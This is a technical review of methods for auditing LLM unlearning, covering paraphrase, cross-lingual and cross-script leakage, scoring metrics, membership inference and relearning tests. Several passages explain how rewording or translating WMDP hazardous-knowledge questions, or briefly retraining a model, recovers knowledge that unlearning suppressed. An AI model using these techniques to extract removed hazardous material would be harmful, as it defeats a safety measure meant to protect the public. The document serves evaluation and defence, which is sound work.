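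Models scored lowest on the three-step questions before unlearning and highest on them afterward. The average model kept 20 percent of its original score on one-step questions and 40 percent on three-step ones. The study has no retain-only model for comparison, so some of the correct answers may be guesses, especially since the people are famous. But a more roundabout clue shouldn't make an author's name easier to guess, so guessing doesn't readily explain the rise from 20 to 40 percent.

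Using a different name for something mentioned in a two-step question raised accuracy by another 2.4 points on average. Prompting the model to solve the question one step at a time made almost no difference.

Shah and colleagues suggest that a model uses different parts of its network to answer direct and indirect questions. They translated the model's internal activations into words, layer by layer. With a direct question, the author's name mostly emerged in the middle layers. With a two-step question, the book emerged in the first 11 of the 32 layers and the author in the later ones. If unlearning mainly disrupts the middle layers, indirect questions could partly avoid the damage. This is plausible, but the evidence only shows where the answers form. A stronger test would disable one route and check whether the model failed only on the matching kind of question.

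Wang, Jing and colleagues, in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 15 unlearning methods on three datasets and report that the models still recalled paraphrased answers. Their tests also reverse relations, for example by asking who Karl's child is when the model learned that "Anna's father is Karl". *Do LLMs Really Forget?* adds that related facts can undermine unlearning even when the model has low confidence in them. An auditor who discards every low-confidence answer could therefore miss facts that would help someone infer the removed one.

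In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) vary the test texts instead of the questions. They observe that a model can appear to have forgotten a novel while tests on fan fiction based on it show almost no forgetting. To create such related texts automatically, they briefly train the original model on the forget set and collect passages that this training makes more likely under the model. They then alter these passages until their embeddings are far from those of the forget set. The resulting text doesn't closely resemble the removed material, but the model could have learned it from that material.

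The researchers ran seven common unlearning metrics on both sets of texts, using three models, two unlearning methods and three forget sets: a fantasy novel, toxic comments and hazardous biology. The results were inconsistent in 61.1 percent of cases, meaning the two sets' average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation. Usually the related texts seemed less forgotten than the originals.

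This is good evidence that a score on the forget set is a poor guide to neighbouring material, but weaker evidence that unlearning failed. The definition of inconsistency compares two sets of texts after unlearning, and some texts are easier to predict than others. The model may also have learned the related material from documents outside the forget set. A retain-only model would help here too, but Jia and colleagues left out metrics that need one because retraining a large model costs too much.

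### Rewording questions about hazardous knowledge

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, on models with seven and eight billion parameters. They reworded WMDP's multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, for instance by replacing technical terms with everyday words or translating the questions, and also tried putting five solved questions on another subject before each one. They report increases in accuracy of up to 1,750 percent.

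That figure comes from the cybersecurity questions, where a Llama 3 model unlearned with LLMU went from 1.0 to 17.8 percent correct when the questions were in Farsi. That is still below the 25 percent expected from choosing letters at random. The biology result is more meaningful. The same model went from 3.0 to 37.4 percent correct when the questions were in Hindi, compared with 71.0 percent before unlearning.

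| Questions | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Best rewording | Correct when the model chose an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% (Hindi) | 48.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.6% | 1.0% | 17.8% (Farsi) | 46.8% |

The last column, for the best rewording, helps explain the scores below chance. The unlearned model often replied with something other than one of the four letters, and Doshi and Stickland counted those replies as wrong. In Farsi, it chose an option for only about 38 percent of the cybersecurity questions, but it got nearly 47 percent of the ones it answered right, about the same as the original model. This is much better evidence of surviving knowledge than the 1,750 percent figure, although the model may have answered mostly the questions it found easiest.

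Rewording the questions didn't always recover the knowledge. None of the rewordings Doshi and Stickland tried meaningfully restored the accuracy of the Llama model unlearned with RMU, and with each of them it was right on fewer than 35 percent of the questions it answered. When they trained this model further on ordinary web text, its biology score rose to 72.0 percent, slightly above the original model's. That text is unlikely to have taught it so much biology, so the model had almost certainly retained knowledge that the rewordings failed to recover.

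Tests that require the model to answer in its own words are more informative about misuse, but few exist. *Leak@k* includes one on the biology part of WMDP. The researchers removed the answer options, sampled many replies to each question, and had an LLM judge compare the replies with the correct option.

A 7-billion-parameter model unlearned with RMU leaked almost nothing when sampled with little randomness, but when randomness was high, leakage clearly rose with the number of replies. But the study has no retain-only model for WMDP, so some of the rise could come from guesses or partial credit for ordinary biology.

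After unlearning with NPO, the same model scored zero no matter how many replies the researchers sampled, but only because it wrote gibberish. In a multiple-choice version with the extra option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", it chose that option more than 90 percent of the time. A model never trained on the material would still write sensible sentences and sometimes guess, so the zero score shows that NPO damaged the model's ability to answer, but it doesn't show what knowledge remained.

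Indirect questions are hard to generate for this kind of material. Shah and colleagues point out that their method depends on the model first describing what it knows, and that models describe specialist subjects inconsistently. Experts would probably have to write and check the questions, which is expensive. Shah and colleagues note that WMDP, which has multiple-choice questions in a single wording, cost more than $200,000 to create.

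## Leakage through translation and changes of script

Translating a question changes its wording more than any paraphrase within one language, so training that makes a model fail on an English question may have little effect on the same question in German. The reply may also be in another language, in which case a detector that compares wording will find almost no overlap with the original text.

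Whether a fact leaks this way depends on four languages: the language the model learned the fact in, the language the developer unlearned it in, the language the auditor asks in, and the language the model answers in. For example, a model might learn from English text when Challenger broke apart. If the developer unlearns that fact in English and an auditor then asks about it in German, the model may be able to answer the German question in English but not in German. Studies differ in which of these languages they vary, which explains some of the disagreement between their results.

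### How far forgetting spreads

Skow and colleagues trained small models from three families on TOFU's invented authors, using one language per model and 27 languages overall. Each model then unlearned 20 of the authors in the same language, and the researchers tested it in 174 combinations of language and script. Of these, 101 are low-resource, meaning that little training text is available for them.

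Their main measure is residual access (R), which the previous section applied to sampled answers. Here it compares probabilities of the reference answer. Suppose that for a Russian question this probability is 0.50 after the model has learned the facts (pFT, for fine-tuning), 0.40 after unlearning (pU) and 0.10 in the retain-only model (pO). Then

R = (pU − pO) ÷ (pFT − pO) = (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.75

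The model has kept three quarters of the access it gained by learning the facts, so unlearning has removed one quarter.

To compare methods fairly, the researchers stopped each run once the model had lost at least 95 percent of its access in the language being unlearned. In the table, a removal above 100 percent means the reference answer became less probable than in the retain-only model.

| | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
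|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, asking and answering in the language learned | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removed, asking in another language, answering in the one learned | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removed, asking and answering in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

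RMU removed the facts completely in the language it was applied to, but fewer than one in five other languages reached 90 percent removal, and in the worst one the model kept three quarters of its access to the facts. With GradDiff, the model still kept about a quarter of its access in the worst language, even though removal averaged 110.5 percent across languages. When an auditor averages over languages, excessive forgetting in some of them cancels out leaks in others.

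These percentages are shares of what a model could do in each language before unlearning, which was often little. Learning the facts raised the probability of the reference answer by 0.82 when both question and answer were in the language learned, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both were in another language. Skow and colleagues left out languages where the gap between the original and retain-only models was below 0.05. Just above that limit, a 75 percent residual is a probability difference of only about 0.04.

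When several dozen languages are tested, the worst result will be partly due to chance. But for RMU, Russian was the worst language for 27 of 70 models, far too often to be a coincidence. For SimNPO, no language was the worst for more than 5 of the 70, so chance may explain more of its worst-language result. An auditor can't choose a single test language in advance, and it would be a mistake to test only obscure ones, since Russian, English and Chinese were all frequent problem cases.

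### The same language in another script

Changing the script alone can be enough to recover an unlearned fact. In one experiment, Skow and colleagues had a model unlearn facts using questions in romanised Hindi (Hindi written in Latin letters) and answers in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script. One question was about the genre an invented author mainly writes in.

| Script of the question | Probability of the reference answer before | After |
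|---|---|---|
| Romanised Hindi | 0.538 | below 0.001 |
| Devanagari | 0.984 | 0.955 |

Unlearning had changed the model's response to one spelling of the question and little else. Even if a retain-only model gave this answer a probability of 0.5, residual access in Devanagari would be 94 percent. If the retain-only probability were lower, residual access would be higher.

On average, unlearning with SimNPO reduced the probability of the answer about 400 times more when the test question used the same script as the training questions. The pattern held in 16 runs with two model families, and also when the two scripts were swapped. Many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters, so chatbot users commonly write in both scripts.

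Script also affects how well forgetting carries over from English. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) translated TOFU into four other languages and added romanised Hindi and Chinese. Unlearning in English carried over better to the romanised versions than to the native scripts. In their later paper, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a Llama 3 model that had unlearned in English passed TOFU's test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but failed it for Hindi in Devanagari.

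Poor translation is unlikely to explain that failure. Bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples per language and accepted 96.5 percent of those in Devanagari, slightly more than the 94.25 percent they accepted in romanised Hindi.

### Facts the model could never give in that language

A low score in another language may only mean that the model could recall few of the facts in that language before unlearning. Xiang and colleagues taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the TOFU facts about fictional authors in English, then trained it to refuse questions about two of those authors. They scored the replies with an entailment model and repeated the unlearning with five different sets of authors. They also tested models that had learned the facts in several languages. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the facts to be forgotten.

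| Learned in | Unlearned in | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Not yet unlearned | 93 | 14 | 11 | 15 | 10 |
| English | English | 3 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| English, Chinese, Russian | Not yet unlearned | 97 | 97 | 19 | 87 | 7 |
| English, Chinese, Russian | English | 4 | 88 | 16 | 83 | 10 |
| English, Chinese, Russian | All three | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

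The model taught only in English scored just 10 to 15 in other languages before unlearning, so its scores of 10 or less in every language afterward are weak evidence that forgetting spread beyond English. Even the original 10 to 15 points may be mostly lucky guesses, since the retain-only model in the *Leak@k* study scored about 17 out of 100 on TOFU in English, also with an entailment model. The 2.95 percent leak rate that Gupta and colleagues found across seven languages may also be low because the model knew little outside English before unlearning.

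The model taught in three languages is a better guide to material that appears on the web in several languages. Unlearning in English hardly affected what it could produce in Chinese or Russian. Forgetting spread further between languages that share an alphabet. In a model taught in English, German and Russian, English-only unlearning lowered the German score from 92 to 45, but the Russian score only from 94 to 84.

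Skow and colleagues got a similar result with models taught in six languages. After English-only unlearning, 55 percent of replies about the forgotten authors disclosed the facts in full. Unlearning in all six languages cut this to 14 percent but raised the share of gibberish replies from 3 to 17 percent. Developers may therefore prefer to unlearn in a few well-chosen languages. An auditor should then test the other languages, where leaks are most likely to remain.

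The language of the answer often matters more than the language of the question. Before any unlearning, Xiang and colleagues told the English-taught model to reply in English to questions in other languages. Its score rose by 61 points on German questions and by 27 to 30 points on Chinese, Russian and Turkish questions. The model could evidently process the questions and retrieve the facts, but could not express them in the other languages. This fits Skow and colleagues' finding that learning a fact in one language helps a model answer questions about it far more when the answer is in that same language.

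An auditor who asks in German and accepts only German replies may miss most of what a German speaker could get out of the model. Auditors should ask each question at least twice, requesting an answer once in the language of the question and once in the language the model probably learned the fact in. They should also put both versions to the original model. If the original model can't answer in a given language, a low score in that language after unlearning is no evidence that unlearning worked.

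### Facts forgotten in one language that survive in another

Separate scores for each language don't show whether the same facts survive. A model could give half the facts in English and the other half in Spanish, and someone who asked in both languages would get them all. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, therefore follow each fact across languages. For a base language A and a comparison language B, they calculate

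persistence from A to B = (facts forgotten in A but still given in B) ÷ (facts forgotten in A)

The Knowledge Persistence Score for language A is the share of facts lost in A that the model still gives in another language, averaged over all the comparison languages. If a model no longer gives 80 facts in English but still gives 12 of them in Spanish and 20 in Afrikaans, the persistence values are 0.15 and 0.25, so the score for English is 0.20.

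The researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, then had it unlearn some of those people in all eight. Neither step used Spanish or Afrikaans. The table gives results for NPO, averaged over the eight base languages.

| Share of facts to forget | Persistence in the other seven languages | Persistence in Spanish and Afrikaans |
|---|---|---|
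| 1% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3% | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Even after unlearning in every language the model had been taught in, a fact it failed to give in one of them still had about a one in three chance of appearing in another at the larger sizes. Facts persisted less often in Spanish and Afrikaans, perhaps because the model had learned fewer of them in those languages.

With 3 percent of the facts to forget, persistence was 0.17 when the base language was English and 0.44 when it was Tamil. The model is probably weaker in Tamil, so it may fail to give a fact in Tamil without having forgotten it. A failure in the model's strongest language is therefore better evidence of forgetting.

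The score also has weaknesses for an audit. It counts a lucky guess in the comparison language as a surviving fact, so it needs a retain-only baseline. Detector errors can raise it too. If the detector misses a leak in Tamil but catches the same fact in English, the score counts the fact as having persisted, even though the model gave it in both languages.

Averaging also understates what a determined user could find. In the example with 80 facts, the score is 0.20, but 20 to 32 of them (25 to 40 percent) survive in at least one of the two languages, depending on how much the lists overlap. For an audit, the share that survives in at least one language matters more than the average, just as the worst-case score matters more than the result for a single phrasing.

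### Why the studies disagree

| | Models | How answers are scored | Result outside the language unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skow and colleagues | Tiny Aya, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 | Probability of the translated reference answer | From 18% to 71% of languages reach 90% removal |
| Xiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 | Entailment | Little left if taught in one language, much if taught in several |
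| Lizzo and Heck | Llama, Mistral and Aya families | TOFU's statistical test | Most methods fail |

Findings conflict most sharply on GradDiff. Skow and colleagues found that it removed more than any other method they tried, while Lizzo and Heck found that it failed TOFU's test even in English. They could both be right, because they measured different things. TOFU's test compares a model with one trained only on the retained data, so a model can fail by forgetting too much as well as too little. Gradient ascent destroyed all of Llama 3's measured abilities, and the resulting model failed the test by a very large margin, though it presumably leaked nothing. In Skow and colleagues' tests, GradDiff often made the reference answer less probable than it was under the retain-only model, which would also fail TOFU's test.

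Lizzo and Heck's conclusion that most methods fail outside the language used for unlearning is weak evidence of leakage, because most of the methods also failed in English. Their failures in other languages may have little to do with language. Only Lizzo and Heck's own method passed in English. It removes from the model's weights the directions most closely tied to the facts.

Lizzo and Heck found that forgetting generally carried over better in Llama 4 than in Llama 3, and in Magistral than in its predecessor Mixtral. Results from older models may therefore underestimate how far forgetting spreads in current ones. But a newly learned fact may also spread more widely in the first place in a model with stronger links between languages.

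The largest uncertainty is about facts that a model learned in its original training. These studies mostly teach a model invented facts in a brief extra round, often in one language, and Xiang and colleagues warn that knowledge from the original training may respond differently to unlearning. Choi, Min and Choo tried removing general knowledge from multilingual models in 2024. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that English data alone produced only weak forgetting in other languages. This resembles the results for models taught in several languages, as one would expect if the original training text stated the same facts in many languages.

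In *Thesis Proposal*, Bronec and Helcl (2026) attribute the confusion to the lack of shared datasets and measures. They plan a common benchmark that combines real facts with invented personal details. Until such a benchmark exists, ranking unlearning methods by comparing numbers from different papers makes little sense.

### Answers in the wrong language

Unlearning can also change the language a model replies in. In a 2025 study, Hwang and colleagues taught Qwen2 seven facts about each of 40 invented people in five languages, then had it unlearn some of them in English only. Afterwards it answered nearly every question in Chinese, regardless of the question's language. The table compares the scores for the facts to be forgotten. ROUGE-L and exact match gave the same results.

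| Language of the question | ROUGE-L | ChatGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| English | 0 | 0.43 |
| German | 0 | 0.43 |
| Korean | 0 | 0.64 |
| Russian | 0 | 0.36 |

The judge found that the replies still gave roughly half the facts, even though a score of zero in four languages suggested perfect forgetting. This matches Answer C in the shuttle example, where the auditor asks in English and receives a correct reply in another language.

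The sample is very small: every score in the table is a multiple of one fourteenth, so the forget set was probably just two people with seven facts each. Some of the facts are also easy to guess, such as a person's gender or which of three levels of education they reached, and random guessing would get about one in five right. The exact leak rate is therefore uncertain, but ROUGE-L clearly failed. For questions in the same four languages, it also scored between 0 and 0.03 on the facts the model was supposed to keep, although the judge found at least 90 percent of those facts in the replies. A sudden drop in the score on retained facts is a useful warning that the metric has stopped working.

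Hwang and colleagues suggest that unlearning makes the English words less likely, so a model with strong links between languages switches to words with the same meaning in another language. The explanation for paraphrased answers within English is similar. Their comparisons support this account of switching. Llama 2, which learned mostly from English text, answered in the language of the question, while the multilingual Llama 3.1 answered English questions in Spanish. Qwen2 stopped switching when the researchers applied unlearning to the facts in all five languages.

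The problem may be milder with other unlearning methods. Skow and colleagues used SimNPO in three languages at a time, and their judge flagged 6 to 13 percent of replies as being in the wrong language, which is still enough to distort an audit. Language identification software can find such replies, and the auditor can then compare each one with a reference answer in the language the model used.

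### Translating first, or judging directly

An auditor has three main ways to score replies in many languages without relying on shared words: translate the replies into English and judge the translations, use a multilingual entailment model, or give the original replies to a multilingual judge.

In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang and colleagues translate both the reply and the reference answer into English with NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, and then ask GPT-4o-mini whether they mean the same thing. This lets an auditor who does not read the original language check the English text, and the judge model only has to be good at English. But a translation error can hide a real leak or produce a false one. The auditor also has to specify the source language for NLLB. If the auditor assumes that a reply to a German question is in German when it is really in Chinese, the translation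 may be useless, so the auditor has to identify the reply's language first.

Tests by Skow and colleagues give some idea of how serious translation errors can be. They translated their questions and answers with GPT-5.2, then used NLLB to translate them back into English. In 19 languages, more than half of the pairs failed or came back malformed, though the first translation or the software may have caused some of these problems. GPT-5.4 also rated translations out of English on how well they preserved names and numbers. On a five-point scale, NLLB averaged about one point lower than GPT-5.2 across 40 languages. GPT-5.4 may favour a model from its own developer, and an audit translates into English rather than out of it. Even so, names and numbers are often what a model is supposed to forget, so an auditor should use the best translator available.

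Names cause particular trouble when the script changes, because a name translated back from Hindi or Chinese can be spelled differently. Both studies by Hwang and colleagues avoid this by leaving personal names in Latin letters in every language, but a real model may not do so.

Xiang and colleagues compared the verdicts of entailment models and direct judging with those of human readers. The table shows the percentage that matched in each language.

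| | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual entailment model | 88.3 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 96 | 94 | 94 | | |
| ROUGE-L | 66 | 62 | 68 | | |

GPT-5 did better than the entailment model in English and German, but the two were about equal in Chinese. With 50 answers, a result of 94 percent could reflect a true rate anywhere from 84 to 98 percent, so the sample is too small to rank them with confidence. There is no comparable figure for translating first.

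There is much less evidence for low-resource languages. The human checks by Xiang and colleagues cover only widely spoken languages, and the human check of the judge that Skow and colleagues used is not broken down by language. Good agreement in German is weak evidence about Yoruba or Igbo. On Belebele, a reading test with four options per question, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Skow and colleagues tested got 91.4 percent right in English but only 30.4 percent in Yoruba and 27.4 percent in Igbo, where guessing would get about 25 percent. A judge of that quality would be useless in those languages, although larger models should do better. If an audited model had the same weakness, its leak scores would be low whether or not unlearning had worked.

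Where native speakers are scarce, the auditor can have them build a small test set for each language. A speaker rewords a hundred reference answers, then makes a copy of each with one wrong name or number. Running the detector on both sets gives its sensitivity in that language and its specificity on near misses. If the detector catches only 60 of the 100 correct answers in Yoruba, a low leak rate in Yoruba is weak evidence that the model has unlearned the material.

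For an audit in major languages, a strong multilingual judge that reads the original reply seems the best first choice, since it avoids translation errors and can handle a reply in an unexpected language. If the judge does poorly on the test set in some language, the auditor can try translating first and keep whichever approach makes fewer errors there. Running both and sending disagreements to a speaker of the language would catch more mistakes than either alone, though not the leaks that both miss.

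### What remains untested for hazardous knowledge

The multilingual experiments described in this section used invented people, biographies, stories and news articles, and none measured leaks of hazardous knowledge. The nearest evidence is the partial recovery that Doshi and Stickland got by translating WMDP questions into Hindi. That test was multiple-choice, so it did not show whether the model could explain the material in Hindi or whether a detector would recognise the explanation.

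Technical knowledge often appears in textbooks and papers in several languages, so the models taught in several languages are probably the closer comparison. If so, English-only unlearning would leave much of the knowledge available in other languages. Detection could be easier than for biographies because formulas, units and Latin species names often stay the same across languages, which helps even a simple search. It could also be harder, because a translator or judge may confuse specialised terms that rarely occur in its training text, and checking its verdicts takes someone who knows both the subject and the language.

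## Checks that look at the model instead of its wording

All the detectors so far examine text the model generates, so they can fail when the model words the answer unexpectedly or doesn't give it. An auditor with more access can measure the probability the model assigns to a supplied answer, or train the model a little further and check whether the knowledge returns. These checks don't have to recognise a reworded reply, but wording still affects them in other ways.

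### The probability of the reference answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score a reference answer, the auditor feeds in the question and the answer together and reads off the probability of each of the answer's n tokens in turn. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but this shrinks with every extra token, so Maini and colleagues adjust it for length:

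adjusted probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Like ROUGE-L, this score gives every word the same weight. Suppose each word of "The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch" is one token, and a model that retains the fact gives each a probability of 0.9. The score is 0.90. If the model loses only the time, so that the probability of "73" drops to 0.1, the score falls only to 0.68. If unlearning instead lowers the other seven words to 0.1 and leaves "73" at 0.9, the score falls to 0.13. The score therefore indicates much more forgetting in the model that kept the time than in the one that lost it.

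Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, divided TOFU answers into the name and the phrasing that many answers share, such as "The full name of the fictitious author". During unlearning, the shared phrasing lost more probability than the name did.

Common phrases are predictable whether or not a model knows the fact being tested. An auditor can avoid this problem by supplying the sentence up to the fact and scoring only the words that state it. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) use this method for that reason in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*.

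### Where the lost probability goes

Scoring one wording also says nothing about the others. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* gives simple arithmetic for a single word. If unlearning pushes the probability of a target word t to zero and changes nothing else about the model's preferences, then the probability of a synonym s becomes

new probability of s = pₛ ÷ (1 − pₜ)

Suppose the target word has a probability of 0.80 and a synonym has 0.15. If unlearning reduces the target's probability to zero and the remaining probabilities are rescaled, the synonym's rises to 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 0.75. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out that the model then outputs nearly the same thing with a different word.

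Real unlearning does change other things, and the effects vary by model. *ReLearn* (2025), which proposes a different unlearning method, found that suppressing the top token in Llama 2 could promote the second most likely one, which may be just as sensitive. Gemma had put nearly all its probability on one token, and the same training spread that probability over random tokens.

Li and colleagues suspected this kind of shift when their model answered "She mainly writes in English", and they tested for it on whole sentences. They sampled a variety of answers from the original model, grouped them by probability, and tracked each group during unlearning. The most probable answers were also the closest in meaning to the original ones. Two common methods, gradient ascent and NPO, at first made this group more probable and the reference answer less probable. Gradient ascent eventually wrecked the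 model, but with NPO the paraphrases stayed likely. In the example about the author who writes in English, the probability of the reference answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, low enough to pass almost any cut-off.

### The Truth Ratio in numbers

TOFU's Truth Ratio compares the probability a model assigns to a paraphrase of the right answer with the probabilities it assigns to five wrong answers in a similar format. Maini and colleagues chose a paraphrase because training on one exact sentence may inflate that sentence's probability.

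For the shuttle, the paraphrase could be "Breakup came 73 seconds into the flight", and the wrong answers could give 37, 52, 90, 110 and 150 seconds. With invented but plausible probabilities, adjusted for length, the ratio works out like this:

| | Reference answer | Paraphrase | Average of five wrong answers | Truth Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
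| After unlearning | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Retain-only model | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The reference answer has become 19 times less probable, and its probability is now lower than under the retain-only model. But the unlearned model still rates 73 seconds as more than three times as probable as the other times, so the Truth Ratio barely changes.

In the Truth Ratio, the comparison with wrong answers seems to matter more than the paraphrase. Dorna and colleagues tested how well 12 scores distinguish models trained on the TOFU facts from models that weren't. The Truth Ratio did best at 0.95, followed by the probability of the reference answer at 0.82, ROUGE at 0.79 and the probability of a paraphrase at only 0.71. A paraphrase can be improbable simply because the model rarely writes that way. Wrong answers in the same style are less probable for the same reason, so dividing one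 probability by the other largely cancels the effect of style.

The Truth Ratio can still mislead because it relies on a single paraphrase. In Li and colleagues' example, the ratio rose from 0.37 to 0.66, which looks like substantial forgetting, but the model still named the right language. An auditor could compute the ratio for several paraphrases and keep the lowest, as in worst-case scoring, provided the retain-only model is scored the same way.

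A model passes TOFU's statistical test if the p-value is above 0.1, as Lizzo and Heck describe. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the unlearned and retain-only models' ratios came from the same distribution. A pass means only that the test found no clear difference, and passing is easier with fewer questions. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A gap of up to about 27 percentage points passes with the 40 questions about two authors, compared with about 9 points with the 400 questions about 20 authors.

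### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference estimates whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest method uses the probability the model assigns to the text, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Plain or repetitive text also gets high probability, so other methods try to correct for this. One of them, Ratio, compares the model under test with a second model.

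In an unlearning audit, the auditor runs the method on the forget set and on similar texts that the model never saw. If the method can't tell the two groups apart, the model passes. Finding texts that are similar enough is hard. For TOFU, Dorna and colleagues generated more fictional authors with the original prompts, but an auditor can't do the same for the Harry Potter books. They note that the alternative is to calibrate against a retain-only model, which real audits usually lack.

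This check may miss material that the model learned from a reworded copy, because the model may score the original text like text it wasn't trained on. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*. They imagine a court case in which a prosecutor can query the model and see its probabilities, but the accused developer may have paraphrased the training data. The judge can't see that data and must choose a cut-off.

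The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on text from five sources, including Wikipedia and medical papers. They trained other copies on paraphrases of that text by three language models. For each passage of prose, they generated three paraphrases and kept the one that best combined similar meaning with few shared words. A harsher version of the procedure also removed headings and other structure and replaced names, numbers and dates with placeholders. The researchers then used nine membership tests to try to distinguish the original training texts from texts that were not in the training data. One of the nine, which looks only at the words in the texts and ignores the model, did no better than chance, so it found no usable difference in wording between the two groups.

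The table gives the range over the five sources for training with LoRA, a common method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. A detection score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives the average knowledge score over the five sources, out of 100.

| Training text | Average detection score | Best method's detection score (Ratio) | Texts Ratio caught with 1% false alarms | Knowledge score |
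|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these texts | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | | 46.7 |
| Original | 0.66–0.69 | 0.84–0.92 | 12–20% | 49.6 |
| Paraphrased | 0.56–0.60 | 0.67–0.75 | 3–8% | 52.8 |
| Paraphrased, without facts or structure | 0.52–0.55 | 0.57–0.63 | 1–6% | 49.3 |

Paraphrasing cut the average method's advantage over chance by more than half. Even Ratio, at a false-alarm rate that a court might accept, missed at least 92 percent of the texts. When the researchers updated all the model's weights instead, detection scores stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 despite paraphrasing. They argue that this still isn't reliable evidence, because paraphrasing shifts the scores enough to make a fixed cut-off unstable.

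The evidence that the knowledge survived is weaker. Three LLM judges scored the models' answers to 325 questions, and the model trained on paraphrases did at least as well overall as the one trained on the originals. But training on the originals had added only about 3 points, so the questions barely measured what the model learned from that text. The model trained on text without names, numbers or dates scored almost the same as the one trained on the originals, which also suggests that the score reflects something other than specific facts. It is reasonable to conclude that membership inference can miss reworded training text, but measuring how much a model keeps while escaping detection needs a better test.

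In an unlearning audit, a clean result on the original text doesn't rule out knowledge learned from paraphrases, translations or summaries. An auditor could query the model with several rewordings of each text and combine the results, but Ertan and colleagues leave that for future work. They also point out that membership inference hardly works on a model's original training data, because the model usually sees each text only once. Hazardous knowledge mostly comes from this original training.

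### Training the model again

A relearning test checks whether a little extra training brings back the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. If the model can give the answers again after training on data that doesn't contain them, unlearning must have only suppressed the knowledge.

The test's reliability depends on the choice of retraining data. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work that retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked questions that those books answer. They instead took a small model that had unlearned ten TOFU authors, picked one book by each author, and retrained the model on questions about the same authors that did not mention the chosen book. After unlearning, the model gave one title as "Tensor Law" instead of "Le Petit Sultan". After retraining, it gave the correct title again, although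 that title was nowhere in the new data. More than 70 percent of such attempts succeeded when the unlearning had been brief, but longer unlearning made recovery harder.

Singh and colleagues ran a relearning test on LPF, their set of historical facts. They retrained each unlearned model either on data unrelated to the facts or on the retain set, which covers the same historical subjects. The table shows worst-case scores in percent. The score before unlearning was 76.

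| Method | After unlearning | After training on unrelated data | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| KL-Div | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| RMU | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| JensUn | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, unlearned for twice as long | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The GradDiff model had forgotten nearly everything by any test of its answers, but training it on unrelated data brought back about half of the facts. The data can't have taught the model those facts, because the same training added only 2 or 3 points for RMU and JensUn. LPF has no retain-only model, so those two methods serve as a control for the others.

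Passing a relearning test is weaker evidence than failing one. RMU held up well against unrelated data here, but the RMU model that Doshi and Stickland retrained on ordinary web text recovered fully on biology questions. The models and the training differed, so a method can pass one relearning test and fail another. JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea", and a short relearning test may not be enough to undo that habit. Singh and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they retrained the model on the removed facts about two of the five historical subjects. The model recovered 5 percent of the facts about the other three after 200 training steps and 15 percent after 1,000.

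### Why the wording of the new data matters

Relearning seems to depend more on sentence form than on subject. Yoon and colleagues had models unlearn ten TOFU authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names with two kinds of data. The first contained questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. The second kind consistently recovered more names, even though the first contained the names being tested. In one case, the second kind recovered names after a few training steps, while the first recovered none.

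The names are invented, and a reply counted only if it gave the full name exactly, so lucky guesses can't explain the result. The researchers also reran an earlier experiment with Harry Potter questions, where meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text worked about as well as text about the novels. That result is harder to interpret because they measured recovery by ROUGE-L against the original model's answers, so some of it may be a return to the old style of answering rather than to the old facts.

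An auditor who picks relearning data by subject alone could therefore miss suppressed knowledge. It would be safer to include data that matches the form of the test questions, and to test the retrained model with reworded questions and a detector that recognises paraphrases.

Yoon and colleagues also found that developers may be able to prevent this recovery by rewording the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. When they did this, the same kind of retraining no longer recovered any names from models trained for at least 50 unlearning steps. The names also lost about as much probability as the stock phrasing, so the forgetting was probably deeper, though retraining on data in another form might still bring some names back.

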